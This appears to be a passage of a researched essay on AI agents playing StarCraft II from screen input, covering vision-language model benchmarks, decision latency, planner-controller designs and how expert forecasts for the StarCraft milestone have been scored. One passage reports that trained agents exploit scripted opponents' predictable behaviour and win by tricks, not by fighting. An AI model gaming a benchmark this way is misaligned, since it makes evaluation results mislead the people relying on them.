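The StarCraft II agents that use the picture are much weaker than AlphaStar, and most of them also receive text or unit data. Many are built on vision-language models, which are general models that take images and text and produce text, including commands. These models are usually not trained specifically on StarCraft and rely on what they learned from the internet.

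### Small battles with a picture and a list of units

*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes AVACraft, a set of 21 StarCraft II scenarios. In a typical scenario, two small armies start close together and fight until one is gone or five minutes have passed. The opponents are scripted programs and Blizzard's built-in player at "VeryHard", the highest level at which it doesn't cheat.

Ma and colleagues compared vision-language models with agents that they trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, but the two groups received very different inputs. Some of the trained agents received only colour pictures, 160 by 120 pixels for the battlefield and 32 by 32 for the minimap. The vision-language models received a full-size screenshot, a written description of the situation, and a list with each unit's number, type, position, health and status. The researchers added the text because exact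 values such as health and weapon cooldowns can be unclear in a picture. The vision-language models therefore had much of the information that the video condition is meant to exclude.

The models could also give orders by unit number, such as telling unit 3 to attack unit 7, or send a unit to a square on a ten-by-ten grid, without selecting anything or moving a mouse.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on average across the 12 scenarios in which the researchers tested several models. The table compares it with Qwen3-VL-30B, the stronger of two smaller open models, on eight of these scenarios.

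| The model's army | Enemy army | GPT-4o wins | Qwen3-VL-30B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 3 Marines | 81% | 50% |
| 5 different Protoss units | 8 different Terran units | 79% | 60% |
| 8 Marines, 2 Siege Tanks | 35 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 53% | 30% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 41% | 20% |
| 2 Marines | 1 Zealot | 23% | 15% |
| 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 5% | 0% |
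| 6 Reapers | 8 Zealots | 0% | 0% |
| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline win rate for vision-language models, 75 to 90 percent, holds only for the easiest scenarios. GPT-4o averaged 31 percent over all 12. The number of games behind these figures is unclear. The reported number is 20 per scenario, but no whole number of wins in 20 games gives a win rate of 81 or 23 percent.

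The models failed completely where winning depends on hit-and-run fighting. Reapers shoot from a distance and Zealots have to get close, so the Reapers must repeatedly fire and step back, and one late step lets the Zealots catch them. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' poor sense of space in crowded fights and their inability to keep up a precise routine over many decisions.

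Much of the success in the easier fights came from the software around the model, which looked up unit statistics, assigned a role to each unit and prompted the model to pick priority targets before giving orders. In the mixed-army scenario, GPT-4 Turbo won 87 percent of its games with all of this help and 20 percent without it.

### Training on the picture alone

The agents that received only pictures did much worse, but their results bear most directly on the milestone. After five million steps of training, the best of them won 27 percent of fights with three Marines on each side. Two others never won. Ma and colleagues report the 27 percent figure in their detailed results, but their summary gives the peak for trained agents as 19.3 percent, which came from an agent that also received text.

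A score of 27 percent in such a simple fight is only weak evidence against learning from pixels, because the experiment was tiny. AlphaStar's agents learned from about 2.3 trillion observations, roughly 460,000 times as many as these agents had. The pictures were also so small that a soldier would be only three or four pixels wide. That would make it hard for an agent to see which enemy is wounded, and so to learn to finish it off.

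The result is therefore a poor guide to what a well-resourced lab could achieve. But it shows that a good image network isn't enough, since the researchers used a modern one with 27.5 million parameters. Training took 65 to 80 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. Adding a text description didn't help one of the agents, which won 18 percent of its fights with pictures alone and 17 percent with pictures and text.

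The comparison also doesn't show that vision-language models are better at learning from what they see. Those models had sharper pictures, exact numbers and a library of facts about the game, while the trained agents had to learn what a Marine was from wins and losses.

### Vision-language models that write their own controllers

*Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Li, Zhao and Pajarinen, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system in which each unit in a small battle has its own vision-language model. The model uses the picture and a text description to choose a subtask, such as concentrating fire on one enemy, and picks or writes a short Python program to carry it out. The program then controls the unit until the model's next turn, 10 to 20 steps later.

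The system starts with a library of such programs. To build the library, the researchers recorded more than 300 battles played by a conventionally trained agent, then had the models analyse the videos and turn the tactics into code.

Li and colleagues tested COMPASS against Blizzard's built-in player in battles with randomised armies. COMPASS ran on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Qwen2-VL-72B, which are all small or old by 2026 standards. With GPT-4o-mini, it won 57 percent of five-on-five Protoss battles, compared with 39 percent for the best conventionally trained agents. It won 39 percent with Terran units, about the same as the best alternative, but only 16 percent with Zerg units, where the best trained agent won 39 percent. When the enemy had six units instead of five, COMPASS won 10 percent or less with every race.

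The picture made only a modest difference. Removing it lowered performance in the Protoss battle by 10 percent, mostly because the models could no longer see the edges of the map and had to infer them from notes about which directions were blocked. Removing communication between the units lowered the win rate far more, from 57 to 6 percent. In this version of the game, only the first unit to spot an enemy could see it, so the others had to learn about it from that unit.

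COMPASS uses vision to help choose a plan, but its moment-to-moment control depends on game data because the Python programs read the text description, not the picture. It wouldn't work in a match with video input unless another component first recognised the units.

### Why a won battle says little about a full game

Players in these scenarios never have to decide what to build, when to expand or what the enemy might be hiding. The armies are already there, usually within sight of each other or a short walk apart, and winning the fight wins the game. In a full game, a player who fights slightly better can still lose to a larger army, and even one who fights brilliantly can lose if an undetected building has just produced something their army can't hit.

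The scenarios also leave out most of the decisions about where to look. A small battle fits on one screen, so an agent doesn't have to choose between watching its army and watching its base.

Computer opponents make the results even harder to interpret. In the older benchmark from which AVACraft took several scenarios, the enemy attacks towards the agent's starting point and stops if its target moves out of range. An agent can learn to exploit this without learning to fight. Ma and colleagues had players and spectators rate replays from 1 (frequent exploitation) to 5 (none). The three most expert raters gave the trained agents an average of 1.3 and the vision-language models 5. There were few raters, but their scores suggest that even the trained agents' low win rates partly reflect tricks that wouldn't work on a person.

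### Full games from text

Language models have done better in full games, but mainly by reading text. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 video games, including StarCraft II. A model received a summary of its resources, buildings, units, research and whatever it had seen of the enemy. It then chose five actions at a time from 72 commands, such as training a Stalker or attacking with several units, and software carried them out. The model always played Protoss against Blizzard's Zerg player at "Hard", two levels below VeryHard.

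GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won all four of their games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 won two, and GPT-5 won one. None of the eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters won a game. Three human novices also played, and one won.

Four games are too few to rank the models. Winning all four is consistent with any true win rate above 40 percent, and winning one, as GPT-5 did, is consistent with a rate from about 1 to 81 percent. So GPT-5 may well be as good at this as GPT-4o.

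Park and colleagues also gave three of the models a picture along with the text. GPT-4o dropped from four wins to two, and Gemini and Claude won as often as with text alone. Again, the samples are too small to show that pictures hurt performance, but there is no sign that they help a model that already has the text. The researchers didn't test any model on StarCraft II with pictures alone.

The strongest opponent that a language model beats regularly in these benchmarks is the built-in player at VeryHard. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model with only 7 billion parameters won 73 percent of 60 full games against it. The model played 20 games as each race, always against the same race. It also won 95 percent of 20 separate games as Protoss against Zerg. In an earlier system, TextStarCraft II, GPT-3.5 won only about 8 percent of games in that matchup,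 even though ready-made scripts carried out its orders.

The system, StarEvolve, has a planner that writes commands in plain language, such as "build a Barracks", and an executor that converts them into orders for particular units. Checkers send back plans that break any of a list of rules and orders that the game wouldn't accept. The researchers then trained the model further on actions that came from won games and were followed by growth in the army or economy over the next 30 seconds. Without the planner, the checkers or the extra training, the same model won one game in 60.

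Some of the rules contain advice specific to this opponent. One example includes a warning that the enemy will launch a fierce attack at three minutes and an instruction to start mass-producing fighting units by two and a half minutes. A professional wouldn't attack at such a predictable time. In the same example game, the two main bases are only 23 map units apart on a 48-by-48 map, which favours building an army quickly and attacking at once. Shen and colleagues report that the trained model's wins against VeryHard took about seven minutes on average.

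VeryHard is also far weaker than the players in the milestone. The final AlphaStar, which probably fell well short of the best players itself, is almost 2,000 Elo points above VeryHard on the scale that Mathieu and colleagues used. Taken literally, that gap means AlphaStar would lose to VeryHard about once in 80,000 games. A language model that beats VeryHard can run an economy and build a sensible army, which the first learning agents of 2017 couldn't do. But we can infer very little from this about how the model would do against a top-ten professional, even with perfect information about the units on the screen.

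### The time problem

In their present form, most of these systems choose actions too slowly to play against a person. Park and colleagues paused StarCraft II whenever a model was choosing its next action, but a real match would keep running.

Ma and colleagues measured how long several models took for each decision in AVACraft:

| Agent | Seconds per decision | Decisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
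| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.8 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.5 | 13 |
| Best trained agent | 0.01 | 6,000 |

The scenarios required two decisions per second of play, so an average fight of 150 decisions covered 75 seconds in the game. GPT-4o needed almost six minutes to make those decisions, which means the fights can't have run in real time.

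StarEvolve also appears too slow for real-time play. Its trained model made a decision about every 1.5 seconds of play and used about 1,400 tokens (word fragments) for each one. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, each decision would take 14 seconds, and a seven-minute game would take more than an hour.

A model that decides once every two seconds makes 30 decisions a minute, while a professional takes several hundred actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because one decision can contain several orders. If GPT-4o issued five orders each time, as models do in Orak, it would reach 130 a minute, about two-thirds of the roughly 200 effective actions a minute that AlphaStar averaged on the ladder.

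The bigger problem is that the orders arrive late. The game advances 52 steps during the 2.3 seconds GPT-4o needs. By then, the soldier it meant to rescue may be dead, and the enemy it meant to attack may have left. In the model battle above for a slightly delayed video agent, an agent with a 2.3-second delay would never have a current order, so its 20 soldiers would always be half as effective. Its opponent, with AlphaStar's reaction speed, would win with about 13 soldiers left. The slow agent would need 26 soldiers instead of 20 to break even.

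Faster hardware and smaller models will reduce the delay. A system five times as fast as GPT-4o would react in under half a second, which is tolerable against a human. But these models plan well largely because they write out their reasoning first, and writing it out causes the delay. A lab would have to give up some of that reasoning to get the speed, at least in battle.

### A slow planner with a fast controller

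The usual answer is to let the large model plan and leave the fighting to something quicker. In a video agent this could work as follows:

1. Every five or ten seconds, a vision-language model looks at recent pictures and a record of what the agent has scouted. It writes a short instruction, for example to build a third base and keep the army at home until two tanks are ready.
2. A small network receives the current picture and the latest instruction several times a second, and moves the mouse and presses the keys.
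3. If something unexpected happens, such as an attack on the base, the small network responds immediately and the large model starts working on a new instruction.

A delay of a few seconds does little harm to planning, since a decision to expand stays sensible for much longer than a decision about which soldier to pull back. A model that can describe the situation in words might also detect the kind of mistake AlphaStar seems to have made on the ladder, such as continuing with a failing plan.

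In COMPASS, battles lasted 60 steps on average, so querying each model every 20 steps gave it about three chances to change its plan. Querying every 10 steps made no difference to the win rate, but querying every 40 steps lowered it from 57 to 40 percent. This suggests that a planner doesn't have to be fast, as long as it can update its plan before the battle changes too much.

This approach did poorly with Zerg units. Zerglings have to reach an enemy to attack it, and Banelings explode on contact, so a good player adjusts their movements several times a second. Li and colleagues blame the long gaps between queries. The programs that the models wrote ran during those gaps but weren't good enough to handle the fighting alone. The researchers suggest replacing these programs with trained networks that react quickly and keeping the vision-language model for strategic supervision.

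That is probably the right direction, but the fast network would still have to read the picture, keep track of units and fight at professional speed, which is most of what makes a video agent hard to build. It would also have to learn to follow instructions that its own information sometimes shows to be outdated. StarEvolve doesn't help here, because its planner and executor are both language models and the executor has to wait for the planner.

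A language-model planner would help most if such agents are still weak at strategy, and little if their weakness is recognising and controlling units under pressure. AlphaStar's training suggests that a network can learn a good deal of strategy without a language model, so a lab might reasonably leave the planner out.

### Reading the screen in other games

Orak contains a cleaner test of how well general models read a game screen. In five of its games, the screenshot shows everything in the text description, so Park and colleagues could give a model the same information as text or as a picture and compare the scores. A score of 100 means a perfect result or, in the farming game Stardew Valley, the profit of a human expert.

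| Game | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, picture | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | 30 | 24 | 13 | 17 |
| Super Mario | 34 | 27 | 38 | 29 |
| Stardew Valley | 81 | 0 | 59 | 8 |
| Baba Is You (a puzzle game) | 20 | 7 | 73 | 20 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In Stardew Valley, the models missed small details in a cluttered picture. Watered soil is only slightly darker than dry soil, and the date, which a player needs to plan the harvest, appears in small print in a corner. Time pressure can't explain the collapse, because the game is slow and the researchers paused it while the model chose its next action. StarCraft II also has many small details, including health bars a few pixels high, and players have far less time to find them.

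Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with the picture than with text in Street Fighter III and 2048, and Gemini scored slightly higher in the same two games. Most of these scores come from only a few attempts, so small differences mean little. The large drops with the picture in Stardew Valley and Baba Is You are less likely to be due to chance, since all three leading models had them.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do. But even a model that reads a paused screen without mistakes and plans very well might lose its army in StarCraft II, because the game continues while the model works out its next move.

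Some agents in other games have already met the input and control conditions that StarCraft II agents usually avoid. Ma and colleagues mention Cradle, which played Red Dead Redemption 2, a large commercial adventure game, using only screenshots and the keyboard and mouse, the same interface the strict rules require. But the player in that game mostly follows a story and doesn't have to beat a skilled human.

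Quake III is a better precedent for competitive play. DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of this first-person shooter, from screen pixels, and published its results in 2019. The agents learned by playing thousands of games with and against one another, much as AlphaStar's agents later did, and beat strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against one pair of agents for 12 hours and still won only about a quarter of their games.

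The Quake result shows that reinforcement learning can train agents to play quickly and effectively against people from pixels, in real time and with an opponent who is partly out of sight. Researchers working on StarCraft could reuse much of the method. But each Quake agent controlled a single character and saw only that character's view, so it never had to divide its attention between an army and three bases or remember what two hundred units were doing. It also had no economy to run. The testers were skilled, but they were not the best Quake players in the world.

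## What researchers forecast, and how the forecasts have been scored

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 had seen none of these agents. Their combined answers gave AI an even chance of reaching the milestone within six years, or by mid-2022. They expected most of the other tasks to take longer. Their combined forecast was 8.8 years for outperforming professional testers on every Atari game, and 17.6 years for defeating the best Go players with no more practice than those players have had. Angry Birds, at three years, and the World Series of Poker, at 3.6, were among the few tasks they expected sooner.

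### How the 2016 answers were combined

Some respondents named years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version of the question), and the others named probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version). Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's predictions, lists the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version. For StarCraft, they were 2 years for a 10 percent chance (mid-2018), 5 years for a 50 percent chance (mid-2021) and 10 years for a 90 percent chance (mid-2026). The last of those dates passed a few months ago.

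To combine the answers, Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Each curve shows how the chance of success rises with time, and comes from the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. The three StarCraft medians happen to lie almost exactly on one such curve:

P(t) = 1 − e⁻ˣ × (1 + x + x²/2), with x = t / 1.87

Here t is the number of years since mid-2016. The curve gives 9 percent after 2 years, 50 percent after 5 and 90 percent after 10. Its values for the dates in between will be useful for scoring.

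Averaging people's probability curves can give a different date from averaging their dates. Suppose one person expects a 50 percent chance after 3 years and another after 15, and both have curves of this shape. The average of their dates is nine years, but the average of their curves reaches 50 percent after about six, because by then the first person is about 90 percent sure and the second about 9 percent sure.

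The combined figure of six years is later than the median of five, probably because it includes the fixed-years answers, which tend to imply later dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years saw an even chance of this within 17 years, while the answers of those who named probabilities implied 34 years. The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. When Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten tasks at the ten-year mark, the fixed-years version gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey team gives them equal weight.

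The small number of respondents is a bigger problem than the difference between five and six years. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, and no task had fewer. If the two versions were split evenly, the figures of 2, 5 and 10 years came from only about a dozen people. With 12 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for a median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The median from another dozen researchers might well have differed by a year or two. Most respondents also worked in universities, so few would have known first-hand what the best-resourced labs could build in a year.

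### How the date moved in later surveys

By the second survey, in summer 2022, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) gives the new median forecast for StarCraft as 2025, then three years away.

Alexander gives the 2016 median as 2020, but Levermore's figure of five years puts it at 2021. Alexander's date is probably a slip, because his 2016 dates for the other 31 tasks all equal 2016 plus Levermore's figure. If the date is corrected to 2021, researchers' expectations for StarCraft moved four years later between the two surveys, compared with a median shift of three years across all the tasks.

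In 2023, about 250 people answered for each task. The expected date moved later for 11 repeated tasks, including StarCraft, and earlier for 21. Grace and colleagues also compared the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023, leaving out the most extreme ones. The average time until AI has a 50% chance of reaching the StarCraft milestone grew by about half a year, but this could easily be random variation, since the confidence interval runs from 0.9 years shorter to 1.8 years longer. Adding half a year to the 2022 median of three years, and counting from October 2023, gives early 2027, but this is only a rough estimate because it adds a change in averages to a median.

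| Survey | Years until an even chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed-probabilities answers | 5 | Mid-2021 |
| 2016, all answers combined | 6 | Mid-2022 |
| 2022 | 3 | 2025 |
| 2023 (rough estimate) | 3.5 | Early 2027 |

Forecasts of general AI moved the other way. The combined date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the third. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The combined date in that survey is 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report that includes no new figure for StarCraft.

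Alexander suggests one reason forecast dates for single tasks keep slipping. People without a worked-out view may pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, and give the same number whenever they are asked. This only partly fits StarCraft, because the forecast wait shrank from five years to three after AlphaStar.

The 2022 answers do not establish that researchers had examined AlphaStar and judged that it fell short. The median respondent to the same survey expected AI to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander counts that task as achieved in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a former champion of the event. If many respondents had missed or discounted that result, they may not have looked closely at AlphaStar's record either.

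### The published verdicts

Levermore judged all 32 tasks in February 2023, counting a task as achieved only if an AI system had publicly done it. He found that 10 had been achieved. He first listed StarCraft among them, but changed the verdict after readers objected that AlphaStar had not beaten the strongest players. AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but Levermore decided that "best" in the survey meant the very best players.

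Levermore's rule is stricter than the survey's, under which a task counts once a lab could do it within a year if it tried. He says his count is probably too low, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, and labs may not disclose everything they have done.

In June 2023, Alexander also marked StarCraft as not achieved. His table shortens the task to beating "the best human Starcraft players" and doesn't mention video or winning half the games. He doesn't explain this verdict, but the obvious reason is that AlphaStar ranked below the top players on the ladder.

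A separate AI Impacts page dates superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, presumably on the basis of AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa that December. Both players were professionals, but the wins are poor evidence that the program was superhuman, given the choice of opponents and the program's speed in battle.

*Atari early* is the only one of these sources that tries to judge what a lab could do, and it calls StarCraft "close". The verdicts differ mainly on how good the opponents must be. None is based on an agent that played from video.

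### Could a lab do it if it tried?

People who think the milestone is already feasible argue that AlphaStar was deliberately slowed down and would otherwise have beaten everyone. They say a lab could train an image recogniser to turn the screen into the data AlphaStar needed, and that nobody has done so only because beating people by clicking faster is uninteresting. Sceptics reply that no program has beaten the best players even with game data, and that no video agent has come near professional level in the full game. A year of work by a large lab might change that, but sceptics regard this as speculation.

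The evidence for the claim about speed is mixed. AlphaStar would probably have won some more battles on the ladder if it could act faster, but its strongest agent was rated an estimated 565 points below the best players of 2019. In DeepMind's shorter training runs, agents without a speed limit were weaker than those with one, and nobody has published a longer run. In any case, the argument fails under the strict rules because they cap speed.

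The claim about the recogniser is too simple. Some of the data AlphaStar relied on doesn't appear on screen, so the lab would have to retrain the game-playing agent as well. DeepMind's Quake agents suggest that this kind of training can work from pixels, though Quake has far less to keep track of.

The two parts of the plan also depend on each other. An agent with unlimited speed gains most by rescuing wounded soldiers, and on the screen it can recognise them only by their tiny health bars, so mistakes in reading the picture would weaken the advantage meant to make up for AlphaStar's lower rating. The plan could still work, but AlphaStar with unlimited speed would do worse from video than its results with perfect data suggest.

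The claim that labs lost interest is the most convincing of the three. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than respondents expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He counted only poker as achieved among the seven game-playing tasks. The other six included Angry Birds, a puzzle game in which the player launches birds at towers of blocks. It has no opponent, no fog of war and no time pressure, and respondents had given the task a 90 percent chance of being achieved within six years. Labs more likely neglected the task than found it too difficult.

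The lack of a successful agent is stronger evidence against feasibility the more likely a lab was to try. Suppose a judge is initially 60 percent confident that the milestone is feasible. If a lab able to reach it had a 10 percent chance of doing so publicly by now, the absence of a result lowers the judge's confidence to 57 percent. If the chance was 50 percent, confidence falls to 43 percent.

However, StarCraft has received more attention than Angry Birds. DeepMind worked on it for years but stopped without achieving play from pixels, which it had called the real challenge. This suggests that the remaining work was not trivial in 2019, although the lab may have had better uses for its people.

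It is easier to argue that the milestone is feasible in 2026 than in 2021, the year by which respondents gave it an even chance, because a lab no longer has to rely on AlphaStar's recipe or budget. Even the most expensive video agent in the cost estimate would take about 6 percent of the computation of a current frontier training run, so a lab could afford a much larger league than DeepMind's and several failed attempts. A larger budget doesn't guarantee victory over the top ten, but it supports the optimists' case much better than the argument about speed does.

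### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

Levermore allowed labs a year to carry out a task once it became feasible, so in February 2023 he scored forecasts only for the first five and a half years after the survey. He also rounded each forecast down to the last probability respondents had given, which for StarCraft was 50 percent at five years. The score is therefore 0.25 whether or not AI had reached the milestone, so his change of verdict didn't affect it. The score would depend slightly on the verdict if he had used the 56 percent read off the curve above, and it would depend heavily on the verdict by late 2026, when the stated probability is 90 percent.

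| Date of scoring | Stated probability | Score if unmet | Score if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, rounded down | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| February 2023, from the curve | 56% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Late 2026 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If a judge kept Levermore's extra year, the 90 percent forecast would not count until mid-2027, and today's score would still be 0.25. The extra year makes sense for a judge who waits to see a working system, but one who directly estimates what a lab could do doesn't need it, because the survey's definition of feasible already includes that year.

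Such a judge will rarely be certain of the outcome. If the judge thinks the milestone has a 50 percent chance of being feasible, the expected score of the 90 percent forecast is halfway between 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41. That forecast has a better expected score than a 50 percent forecast only if the chance of feasibility is above 70 percent.

Rounding has a larger effect on Levermore's comparison forecasts. One of these multiplies every time respondents gave by 1.2. This moves the 50 percent chance of reaching the StarCraft milestone from five years to six, just past his cutoff, so the stated probability drops from 50 to 10 percent. Because the milestone was unmet, the slower forecast scores 0.01 and the real one 0.25, although their dates differ by only a year.

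### What one task can show about the forecasters

Changing the definition of the task can turn the forecast from too optimistic to too pessimistic. If the survey had asked about beating a professional with game data, AlphaStar would have met the milestone in December 2018, when the forecast curve stood at only about 15 percent. The respondents would then have been too pessimistic. For the milestone as written, they look too optimistic unless a judge accepts without a demonstration that it is feasible. They may have correctly predicted how quickly StarCraft programs would improve but wrongly expected a lab to switch to video and keep working until it met the milestone.

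One miss does not show that forecasters are overconfident, since even well-calibrated forecasters should be wrong on one in ten of their 90 percent predictions. It is some evidence of overconfidence, because a miss is four times as likely from forecasters whose 90 percent predictions come true only 60 percent of the time. But scoring 0.81 for a miss on StarCraft, instead of 0.01 for a correct forecast, raises the average score over 32 tasks by only 0.025.

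Levermore gave the 2016 respondents a score of 0.21 across all 32 tasks, slightly better than always saying 50 percent. The score was worse when he moved every date earlier or later, and much worse, at 0.31, when he shuffled the dates among the tasks. The respondents therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks would come first. Alexander found no general bias toward early or late dates. Six tasks were achieved before the median date, and six were achieved later or were overdue.

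Alexander is much less impressed by the 2022 respondents. By his count, nine tasks were achieved earlier than they expected and none later, and some had been achieved before the survey began. The order they predicted had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. He suspects that the 2016 respondents did well partly because guessing "several years" happened to suit that year. The StarCraft forecasts can't be used to test this idea, because nobody has shown whether a lab could have met the 2016 survey's dates or the 2022 survey's date of 2025.

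The StarCraft forecast is more informative as part of a group. In Levermore's table, nine tasks have a 90 percent date no later than mid-2026, so if the forecasts are well calibrated, about eight of the tasks should be feasible by now. In 2023 he counted four as already achieved: sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The other five were StarCraft, Angry Birds, telephone banking, folding laundry and beating novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

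If only StarCraft and Angry Birds were still unmet, the record would be unremarkable, since well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of the nine tasks about 23 percent of the time. If all five were unmet, the chance of such forecasters doing that badly would be less than 0.1 percent. Both figures assume that the tasks succeed or fail independently, but three of the five are video games, and a single shift in what labs chose to work on could have delayed all three.
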